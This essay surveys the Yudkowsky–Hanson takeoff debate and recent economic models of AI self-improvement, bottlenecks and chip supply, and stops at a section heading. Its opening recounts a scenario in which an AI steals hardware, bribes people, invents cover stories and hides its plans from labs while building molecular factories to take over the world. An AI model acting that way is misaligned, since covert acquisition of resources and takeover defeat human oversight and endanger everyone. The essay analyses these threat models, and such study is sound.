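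The two men discussed production again under Hanson's post about where manufacturing will take place. Hanson had argued there that even fully automated production need not be local, and Yudkowsky agreed with most of the post. Hanson then concluded that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to build what it needs to take over the world without anyone noticing.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI somewhat cleverer than people could invent cover stories or pay bribes. It might also be able to order proteins openly from outside companies, as most laboratories already did, without raising alarm. Hanson said it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why, given that ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can reproduce themselves. Hanson replied that this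 required extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine that had visibly done nothing but order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky later set out a sequence in which the AI first improves itself with hardware it buys or steals. It then learns to predict how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that can return the finished molecules within about three days. It uses these molecules to build better molecular factories, and the factories to build faster processors.

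Part of this has happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, far ahead of competing programs. DeepMind published the method the following year, and a university group came close to matching it at about the same time. But nobody has built a general molecular factory. Designing a self-copying industry and fixing everything that goes wrong with it requires knowing much more than how proteins fold. The AI would also depend on the laboratories that make its proteins until its own factories worked, and it would have to hide its plans from them until then. Hanson doubted that any mind could get the design right with so few experiments, and this still seems to be the strongest objection.

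### How local did he think a takeoff would be?

Yudkowsky gave his fullest treatment of locality in 2013. If knowledge helps people gain more knowledge, he noted, the country that knows the most should pull further ahead, yet China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. He argued that knowledge crosses borders, so a country that is behind can easily import what others have learned. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because chimpanzees could not acquire human genes.

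He then described two extremes. In the most local case, there are only a few leading projects, which publish little and whose AIs can't share what they learn. One of them gets k above 1 with an improvement that nobody else has, and its progress is so steep towards the end that a seven-day lead is enough to shut down every competitor. In the most global case, there are many projects with similar AIs. An AI gains much more from selling a discovery than from keeping it, and most of what improves any one AI comes from outside it. Yudkowsky stressed that these features needn't go together, so the truth could be a mixture.

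The present situation looks mixed. There are only a few leading developers, and they keep many of their methods secret, as in the local case. But their systems are similar in design, and they sell access worldwide, as in the global case. One commenter who sided with Yudkowsky on sharing still credited Hanson with an obvious advantage for expecting large projects that sell their output to the world.

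Yudkowsky thought that large enough returns would outweigh all these details. If a project discovered a trick that gave it superintelligence and molecular manufacturing within five seconds, no rival would find the same trick in time, and the project would gain far more by keeping it than by selling it. He didn't consider such an extreme case plausible, but he did expect k to be large, and this was his main reason for expecting a local takeoff. The difficulty of sharing between AI systems was a lesser reason. Someone who thinks k will be modest has much less reason to agree with him, especially now that sharing has become easier.

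He also took Hanson's view more seriously than he had in 2008. He had moved significantly towards thinking that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", both because of Hanson's argument about standards and because chess programs had improved faster once their authors shared code. He added that local and global takeoff might be close enough for policy to decide between them, for example by giving one project enough money and computing power to stay ahead.

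A global takeoff would not have reassured Yudkowsky. He pointed out that AIs that traded improvements with one another still couldn't install them in human brains. The AIs' economy would grow without people, who would be like a poor country in which nobody can invest. This is a serious worry, but it concerns what happens to people and would apply even if no project ever got far ahead of the others.

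In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He has also said that GPT-3 showed reality to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because such a simple design could do so many different things. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would generalise widely, though Yudkowsky did argue that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs. He has a good case on speed and breadth, but the same years are less favourable to him on locality, since several companies made this progress at about the same time, using similar designs and a great deal of hardware bought from others.

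## How much does buying inputs slow a self-improving project?

The posts by Yudkowsky and Hanson contain one short calculation of how much dependence slows a project. If a firm makes 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a 50% gain in its own output raises the total by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought so small a gain would be too small to notice, since companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their own scientists that reduce their potential by more than 10%.

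### How much does a project have to do for itself?

Neither man turned this calculation into a general rule, but it is easy to extend. What follows is a simple illustration, and neither of them proposed it. Let s be the inside share, the fraction of the progress a project uses that it produces itself, and let k be the feedback gain on the work it does inside. Each unit of improvement then leads to s × k further units, each of those leads to s × k more, and the total is

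1 + sk + (sk)² + … = 1/(1 − sk), as long as sk is below 1.

If sk is above 1, meaning s is greater than 1/k, each round is larger than the last and growth sustains itself.

With a k of 1.5, the threshold is an inside share of two thirds. At a share of 50%, the process multiplies an improvement by 4 and then stops. At 65% it multiplies the improvement by 40 before stopping, and at 80% it continues without limit, with each round 20% larger than the one before. A small change in the inside share therefore has a much larger effect near the threshold than far below it. Yudkowsky's firm, with an inside share of 1%, would need a k above 100 to pass the threshold.

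Doing everything inside isn't enough either. Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Running it on its own code may make it 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't help it find further improvements. Its k is close to zero even though its inside share is 100%.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition that also allows for research getting harder. His reproduction number is

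R = closure × gain ÷ hardening,

and progress amplifies itself when R is above 1. The gain is how much better AI raises the productivity of AI research. Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next system, and hardening is how quickly further improvements become more difficult. Closure resembles the inside share, but a laboratory can have high closure while people still do much of the work, provided that they check and use the AI's results efficiently. In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. A project could thus buy its way to very rapid progress while staying below the threshold, and it would slow down once its purchases stopped growing.

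In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate whether the feedback is now strong enough for AI progress to accelerate even if outside inputs such as staff and chips stayed fixed. They treat the feedback loop as a chain of steps, each with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, so one weak step weakens all of it. They measure AI ability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, and calculate that progress would accelerate only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, which is too little, though they think the figure has been rising.

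The 9% is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, called their calibration "very loose". They looked at possible shortages of data, chips and experiments and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A project with a low inside share can't sustain its own growth, but AI progress as a whole still might. Suppose that ten equal laboratories each make a tenth of the progress they all use, again with a k of 1.5. Each laboratory's s × k is only 0.15, but together they make all the progress, so the figure for the group is 1.5 and the group runs away. Burtsev shows more generally that a network of research organisations can amplify its own progress even when none of its members could do so alone. The result would be a global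 takeoff, close to the view that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson in 2013, in which no single agent ever contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science.

### What if the inputs have to grow together?

The rule above treats the inside share as fixed, but a project that speeds up its own work also changes that share. Suppose that building a new AI system takes 100 days, 90 for the project's own work and then 10 for work that outsiders do. If the project becomes 100 times faster and the outsiders don't, the job takes 10.9 days. It is about nine times faster than before, and even infinite speed inside would make it only ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the point about machines with many processors. If p is the fraction of the work that speeds up and f is how many times faster it gets, then

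overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/f).

The outsiders' part now takes up 92% of the time, so the inside share has in effect fallen from 90% to 8%. With a k of 1.5, this share starts well above the two-thirds threshold but drops below it once the project's own work is 4.5 times faster. At that point the whole job is only 3.3 times faster. Runaway growth can therefore end even if every supplier keeps selling to the project.

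How tight this limit is depends on whether the project can use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the most that output can grow if some tasks become infinitely productive while the rest stay the same:

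ceiling = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is now the share of costs that the improved tasks accounted for at the start. When σ is 0.5, this is the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Applied to a project that becomes infinitely good at its own work, the formula gives these limits:

| σ | 50% of costs inside | 90% inside | 99% inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
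| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

So a project that does 99% of its own work could hit a ceiling at seven times its starting output, or a million times, or it could have no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy as a whole, but the right figure for chips and AI researchers is in dispute. These ceilings hold only if the outside inputs never improve. If those inputs grow by half each year, so does the ceiling.

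The same model can be used to estimate the share of a project's gains that would go to its suppliers, which Hanson left open. In a competitive market, the price of each input equals the value that one more unit of it would add. As a project's own work becomes abundant, an extra unit of it adds less, and the price of the scarce outside input rises. In the example of the 100-day job, with σ at 0.5, the outsiders' share of the costs would rise from 10% to 92%. This is probably the best support for Hanson's remark that a winner's suppliers gain too. That support is weaker if the project has signed long contracts at fixed prices, or buys so much that it can bargain the price down.

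### Can a buyer outgrow its supplier?

Hanson has argued that small parts of the world find it hard to grow faster than the whole, but some have done so for a long time. Yudkowsky mentioned the investor Warren Buffett, whose company outgrew the economy mostly by reinvesting its profits. An AI project could grow in a similar way by selling its services and spending the money on chips. The rule about the inside share leaves this out, but Cunningham and colleagues include it as an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more computing and data.

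In another hypothetical example, such a project starts out buying 5% of a supplier's output. It triples its purchases each year, while the supplier's output grows by 50% a year.

| Year | Supplier's output | Project's purchases | Left for everyone else | Project's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 1 | 150 | 15 | 135 | 10% |
| 2 | 225 | 45 | 180 | 20% |
| 3 | 338 | 135 | 203 | 40% |
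| 4 | 506 | 405 | 101 | 80% |

The project's share doubles every year and reaches the whole output after about 4.3 years. By then its purchases have grown 115 times and the supplier's output less than six times. From that point on, its purchases can grow only as fast as the supply. Dependence hasn't stopped the project from outgrowing its supplier, but it has put a limit on how long that can last. In general,

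years until the limit = ln(1/starting share) ÷ ln(project's growth factor/supplier's growth factor).

The same project would have 6.6 years if it started out buying 1% of the output, but only two years if it started out buying 25%.

The other buyers might not worry until late, because their purchases keep growing for three years before they halve in the fourth. They also keep the chips they bought earlier. Even in year 4, when the project takes 80% of new chips, it has received less than half of all chips delivered since the beginning.

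This arithmetic leaves out prices. To take chips from other buyers, the project has to outbid them. Those buyers will give up their least valuable uses first, so each further chip is likely to cost more. The project may run out of money before the supplier runs out of chips. But high prices encourage suppliers to expand, and suppliers can use AI to improve their own work. That would give the project more time, although rivals could buy the extra chips too. The project might also switch to another kind of chip or learn to manage with fewer.

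### One bought chip

Growth can be quite different when a machine can't be built without a bought part. Yudkowsky's machine that made 99% of itself still needed a chip from outside. Suppose such machines can double in number every month, each new one needs one chip, and the only seller delivers 1,000 chips a month. One machine becomes 1,024 in ten months. The next doubling would take 1,024 chips, but only 1,000 arrive, and from then on the total rises by 1,000 a month. After twenty months there are about 11,000 machines, whereas without the limit there would be more than a million.

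If N is the number of machines, r their natural growth rate and c the supply of chips, then

dN/dt = rN or c, whichever is smaller.

Growth is exponential until N reaches c/r and linear after that. Adding 1,000 machines almost doubles the total in the eleventh month but raises it by only about 10% in the twentieth.

Having to buy the chip doesn't slow the machines until the supply runs short, and from then on the supply of chips alone determines how fast they grow. Someone who watched them for the first ten months, or who knew only that they made 99% of themselves, could easily conclude that they were self-sufficient.

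Using fewer chips per machine would help for a while. If each machine needed a tenth of a chip, the seller could supply chips for 10,000 machines a month, enough for a little over three more doublings. To keep growing exponentially, the machines would have to keep reducing their chip use, learn to make the chip, or help the seller expand. If the seller's output grew by half each year, the number of machines would eventually grow at the same rate.

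### How long does each round take?

A project that buys its inputs also has to wait for them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one round of a feedback loop its "generation time". He shows that if this time can't fall below some minimum, growth can never reach infinity by a fixed date, no matter how much each round adds. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical case of engineers on chips, growth does so only because each round takes half as long as the previous one. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero in reality.

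A fixed generation time offers limited reassurance, because growth can still be much faster than exponential. Suppose a project starts with an ability of 10 and each year adds the square of its current ability. It reaches 110 after one year, 12,210 after two and about 149 million after three. Waiting a year for new chips would hardly slow such a project.

Delays matter more when feedback is only just strong enough for improvements to amplify themselves. In Burtsev's model, however fast the research goes, the rate of amplification can't exceed the natural logarithm of R, divided by the delay. If R is 1.2 and a new system takes a year, the effect of an improvement doubles every 3.8 years at best. If a new system takes three months, it can double in just under a year.

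A real project would have several loops of different lengths, since it can change its software in weeks but may wait years for a new generation of chips. The first chain reaction in Chicago also had both fast and slow loops. Yudkowsky notes that k was only 0.9946 without the late neutrons, slightly too low to keep the reaction going, so the neutrons that slowed it also made it self-sustaining. Likewise, if a project's software loops had a strength of 0.9 and its chip loop added 0.2, its growth would sustain itself, but at the pace of the chip industry. If the software loops alone added up to more than 1, the project could keep accelerating while it waited for chips. Yudkowsky was describing this case when he wrote about an AI that could reinvest its gains without first building new chip factories.

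### What do economists' models find?

Economists have built much fuller models of growth with bottlenecks, usually for a whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the scarce input is human labour, which improves slowly while machines improve fast. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of the US economy, total output would rise by less than 20%.

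They also simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines throughout the economy improve at the pace they historically have in private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income goes to infinity around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this extreme case, with feedback about twice as strong as an explosion requires, automating the last bottlenecks takes about forty years. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

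The dates deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to judge long lists of tasks. From those judgments, they estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on these measurements. Jones (2026) makes it in general terms in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he expects the large gains to come only after the vast majority of bottlenecks are gone.

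Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much faster result. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. They agree with Jones and Tonetti that unautomated tasks hold growth back, but differ greatly over how soon those tasks might disappear. The explosion Davidson and colleagues describe also draws on other research sectors and the whole economy's income, so it is better evidence for a fast takeoff than for a local one.

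All these results depend on how the modellers treat substitution. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a single fixed number for how well AI and human labour can replace each other. According to its documentation, the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time. A project that runs short of an input has good reason to look for a way around the shortage, so a fixed number may be realistic over a few months but much too pessimistic over a decade.

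*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the least weight to bottlenecks. It puts the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50% if AI automates nearly everything, but it calls bottlenecks a relatively weak objection because output could still rise enormously before they stopped it. Such temporary gains may matter even more to a race between projects than to an economy, which would only become richer. A project that works ten times faster than its rivals for two years before stalling for lack of chips may already have made discoveries that they would need many years to match.

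## Could a project take off on the chips it already has?

If better software is enough, a project could become far more capable before it needed more chips, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008. The current argument comes mainly from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might cope with very advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. They call runaway progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

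### How the loop works

Software here means everything except the hardware: the network's design, the training method, the data, and the programs that let a finished model use tools. Better software can produce the same abilities with less computing, or it can add new ones.

Suppose a developer has trained an AI that can do everything its researchers do. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained the AI can then run many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated this number at hundreds of thousands for a leading system in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The copies look for better algorithms. If they find a way to run each copy with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which then look for the next improvement.

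Improvements also get harder to find. Progress still speeds up if each doubling of the AI's efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before, but slows down if it takes more. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in which one AI writes one research paper a month and the first doubling takes two papers. After two months there are two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the research needed keeps growing by the same factor, each later doubling is quicker still, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

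Eth and Davidson describe this with a number, r, the returns to software research. It is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If R is that total and S is the level of software, then S grows as R^r. Once AI does the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to S, so

dR/dt ∝ R^r,

which runs away if r is above 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the formula gives these results:

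| r | Time for each doubling | Software after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 13 times better |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46 times better |
| 1 | the same | 4,096 times better |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | infinite after about 9 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | infinite after less than 3 months |

Physical limits rule out the infinite values in the table, and r must fall towards zero as software approaches the best that the chips can run. Even in the rows where r is below 1 and progress keeps slowing, software could improve dozens of times over in the first year.

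To estimate r, Eth and Davidson looked at how much human research past improvements had taken. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after training, which gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made this progress with a growing supply of computing. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if AI could do all the research and people did nothing to slow it down.

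### Software, chip designs and factories

An AI could also improve the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions by how much of the chip industry AI has to take over. In a software explosion, AI improves only software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, but people still build and run the factories. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build and run the factories, including the mining and construction this requires.

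| Explosion | What the project still needs from outside | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | electricity and upkeep for its existing chips | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% |
| AI-technology | chip companies' knowledge and factories | many months to make enough new chips | about 75% |
| Full-stack | land, raw materials, energy and much of industry, until its robots can supply them | years to build new factories | about 90% |

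The percentages are rough guesses, and they assume that AI has already taken over the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. The explosion that needs the least from outside is also the least likely to sustain itself. A factory whose robots build more factories can double its output by doubling its inputs, but doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the output of ideas.

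Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over software research first, because AI developers have direct access to their own work and can generate the data they need to automate it. Much of the knowledge in chip research, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. Hanson made a similar point about manufacturers who don't fully understand how they achieve their quality. An AI developer may therefore be able to automate its own staff long before it can automate ASML's.

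They also estimate how far each kind of progress could raise effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, before reaching physical limits. Software could raise it by about twelve orders of magnitude, better chip technology by another six, and more factories on Earth by another five. If that is roughly right, most of the room for improvement doesn't depend on chip makers. But the software estimate is by far the most speculative of the three.

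### Do experiments need more chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. If a million AIs doing research had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, most might spend their time waiting for results. Thinking and experiments would then be complements, and experiments would limit the gains from faster thinking, as in Amdahl's law.

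Eth and Davidson have several replies. With better algorithms, each experiment needs less computing, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and spend more time on prompts and tools, which take little computing to test.

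Algorithms that let experiments use less compute may not let a developer run more useful experiments on the chips it has. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out that such algorithms also reduce the compute needed for the leading models. If the developer uses the saved compute to train a larger model, and useful experiments have to be nearly as large as that model, it can run no more of them than before.

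Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the computing used for training. They then estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, from how much the companies shifted toward computing as it became cheaper relative to staff. A larger shift implies a higher σ, and a value above 1 means the two inputs are substitutes.

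In their basic version, σ is 2.58, so researchers and computing are easy to substitute for each other. The other version replaces computing with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its leading model. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

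Both versions use the same data, but they disagree because one counts units of computing and the other counts full-size experiments. The price of a unit of computing fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which means they were substituting it for other things. But the leading models grew even faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

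We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of computing another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. A year later, both were among the economists who, with Cunningham, called these findings inconclusive.

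How much AI could raise research output on fixed chips depends heavily on σ. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With that share and a σ of 0.5, the ceiling formula in the previous section implies that unlimited thinking at no cost would raise research output by only half. With a σ of 1 or more, there would be no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

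More recent models have mostly avoided the problem. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set σ to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions that experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves them out to focus on the tasks that only people can do. In that model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that require people.

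Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run a proper test by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. Even these answers would probably be better evidence than anything published so far.

### How fast is software improving?

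Economists measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates of the yearly gain differ a good deal:

- 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, counting only the main phase of training;
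- 3 times, also for the main phase;
- 3.5 times for everything that goes into a model;
- 10 times for everything, in an estimate from February 2026.

The highest figure is the most recent, and it is among the hardest to check because developers have published little about how much computing they have used since 2024.

These differences are large enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1, exactly the threshold between progress that slows down and progress that keeps accelerating. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the return would be about 0.4, and if it grew tenfold, about 2.1.

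Even those figures are too high for a project with no new chips, because part of the growth in research effort came from chips. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r on a fixed stock of chips is the return to all research effort multiplied by the share of that effort that comes from thinking rather than experiments. If the share is a half, a return of 1 gives an r of 0.5, and even the tenfold estimate gives only about 1.05. Their own median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It is higher partly because they expect AI researchers to become smarter as well as more numerous. That expectation is reasonable, but it makes the case for an explosion depend on an adjustment that nobody has been able to measure.

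Another reason for doubt is that algorithms may have improved fastest for the largest models. If so, some of the improvement may help only developers who keep adding computing power, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon have better algorithms than it could use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. If they had been short of chips, they might have looked for and found other algorithms.

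### How much of the research does AI already do?

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies' own reports about themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures up to the summer of 2026:

- Anthropic's engineers estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code each engineer added per day had risen about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
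- When Anthropic compared research decisions by its Mythos Preview model with those of its own researchers, the model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025.
- OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI on coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI research itself has become. Writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress, and a share that grows a hundredfold can still be small if it started near zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times.

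In test results published by the companies, AI generally beats people at making programs more efficient, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but it often fails at complicated debugging. Whitfill and Wu mention one of the earliest practical successes, a system called AlphaEvolve that reduced the time Google needed to train a language model by 1%.

METR has also compared AI with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. The AI found some cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This is only one task, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a single run of the AI. But it fits a pattern they think could be common, in which AI quickly uses up the easy improvements and then stalls. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity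 can become at most twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues also use Anthropic's fourfold figure, spread over sixteen points on Epoch AI's index, to estimate a 9% gain per point of AI ability. That is below their 15% threshold for a software explosion, and METR's survey figures would give only 2% to 4% a point. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same method puts the threshold at about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. So the published figures don't show that a software explosion has begun, but they aren't good enough to rule it out.

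### How far ahead could software put one project?

Davidson and Houlden estimated how large a burst of software progress would be. They assume that once AI can do all the research, software at first improves between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did in the early 2020s, with a median of 8, and that it can become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. They ran their model many times with different values. In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of ordinary progress in one year without any new chips. In about 20%, it made ten or more years of ordinary progress in one year.

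*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes its estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers are not very reliable. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one author agreed that the limits of software are far more uncertain than the paper's range suggests, which makes very dramatic explosions more likely than it estimated. But the estimate could also be too high, because it sets σ to 1. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, σ would be below 1 and the burst would be much smaller.

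Suppose one project automates its research three months before its nearest rival, and its software then improves eight times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra computing. Without new chips, the project would therefore progress four times as fast as usual, making a year's progress in three months. If the rival then automated its research and improved at the same speed, it would still be three months behind, but that gap would now equal a year of ordinary progress. The rival would catch up three months after the leader's software stopped improving.

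So a software burst makes an existing lead much more valuable without making it last longer. The leader has to do something decisive while the burst continues, or use its advantage to slow its rivals down. How long the leader has also depends on whether rivals can copy its methods, as they have often done so far.

Even a modest burst of software progress could give the leader most of the world's effective compute for a while. A project with 10% of the world's AI chips would need software nine times as good as everyone else's to match all of them together. Three years of software progress at recent rates multiplies effective compute by about a thousand. If the project gained that much while the others' software stood still, it would have more than a hundred times their combined effective compute. At recent rates, a hundredfold lead is only about two years of progress.

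The project's lead would also be limited to AI, and would not amount to an advantage over the world's factories, armies and eight billion people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress may speed up mainly in work whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that became very good at improving AI might get better much more slowly at running a chip factory or winning an election.

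Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a much larger burst, a million-fold rise in effective compute, might do. It could turn 30,000 automated researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed. A project with that workforce would hardly need other people's discoveries in AI, and might soon overtake their research in many other fields. But it would still have the same number of chips, which would wear out over the following years, and would need somebody's factories to make more.

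Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold, a fairly small burst, and then slows down, so further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. Power would then be spread more widely, because the companies and countries that make chips would control what the leader needed next. On the central estimates, this scenario seems more likely than one in which a project takes over the world with the chips it already has. But the leader would have far better AI than anyone else, and it could offer chip makers better designs or large profits in return for their next few years of output.

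## What do the leading AI developers buy from others today?

Chip makers have already promised much of their output for the next few years, so a project with a sudden lead in software would have to outbid customers who signed contracts earlier. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that AI developers use, is one of those customers. By late October 2026 it had committed to buying $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Most of the latest increase was for memory.

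### Lithography machines

ASML sells very few EUV machines. It shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028. That would mean roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). By October, ASML's finance chief expected demand to exceed even this expanded capacity. Customers were already placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030. The 17 EUV machines that ASML sold in the third quarter brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each.

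Foundries keep using the machines they already have, so 30% more new machines a year doesn't mean 30% more chips. A model due in early 2027 will also be faster, processing up to 260 wafers (discs of silicon) an hour instead of 230. ASML sells upgrades for older machines, which add capacity sooner than a new machine or factory can. Processor and memory makers compete for ASML's equipment, and memory makers accounted for 46% of its equipment revenue in the quarter.

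ASML can raise production only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for its machines, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report counts 5,100 suppliers and warns that the company relies heavily on a few of them for parts it can't get elsewhere. It adds that engineers with the right skills are scarce and usually can't come from other industries. Factory space doesn't seem to be a constraint, since ASML's planned expansion needs no new clean rooms, according to a summary of its July investor call in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Canon and Nikon are ASML's main rivals, but only in older machines that use deep ultraviolet light.

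### Manufacturing and packaging

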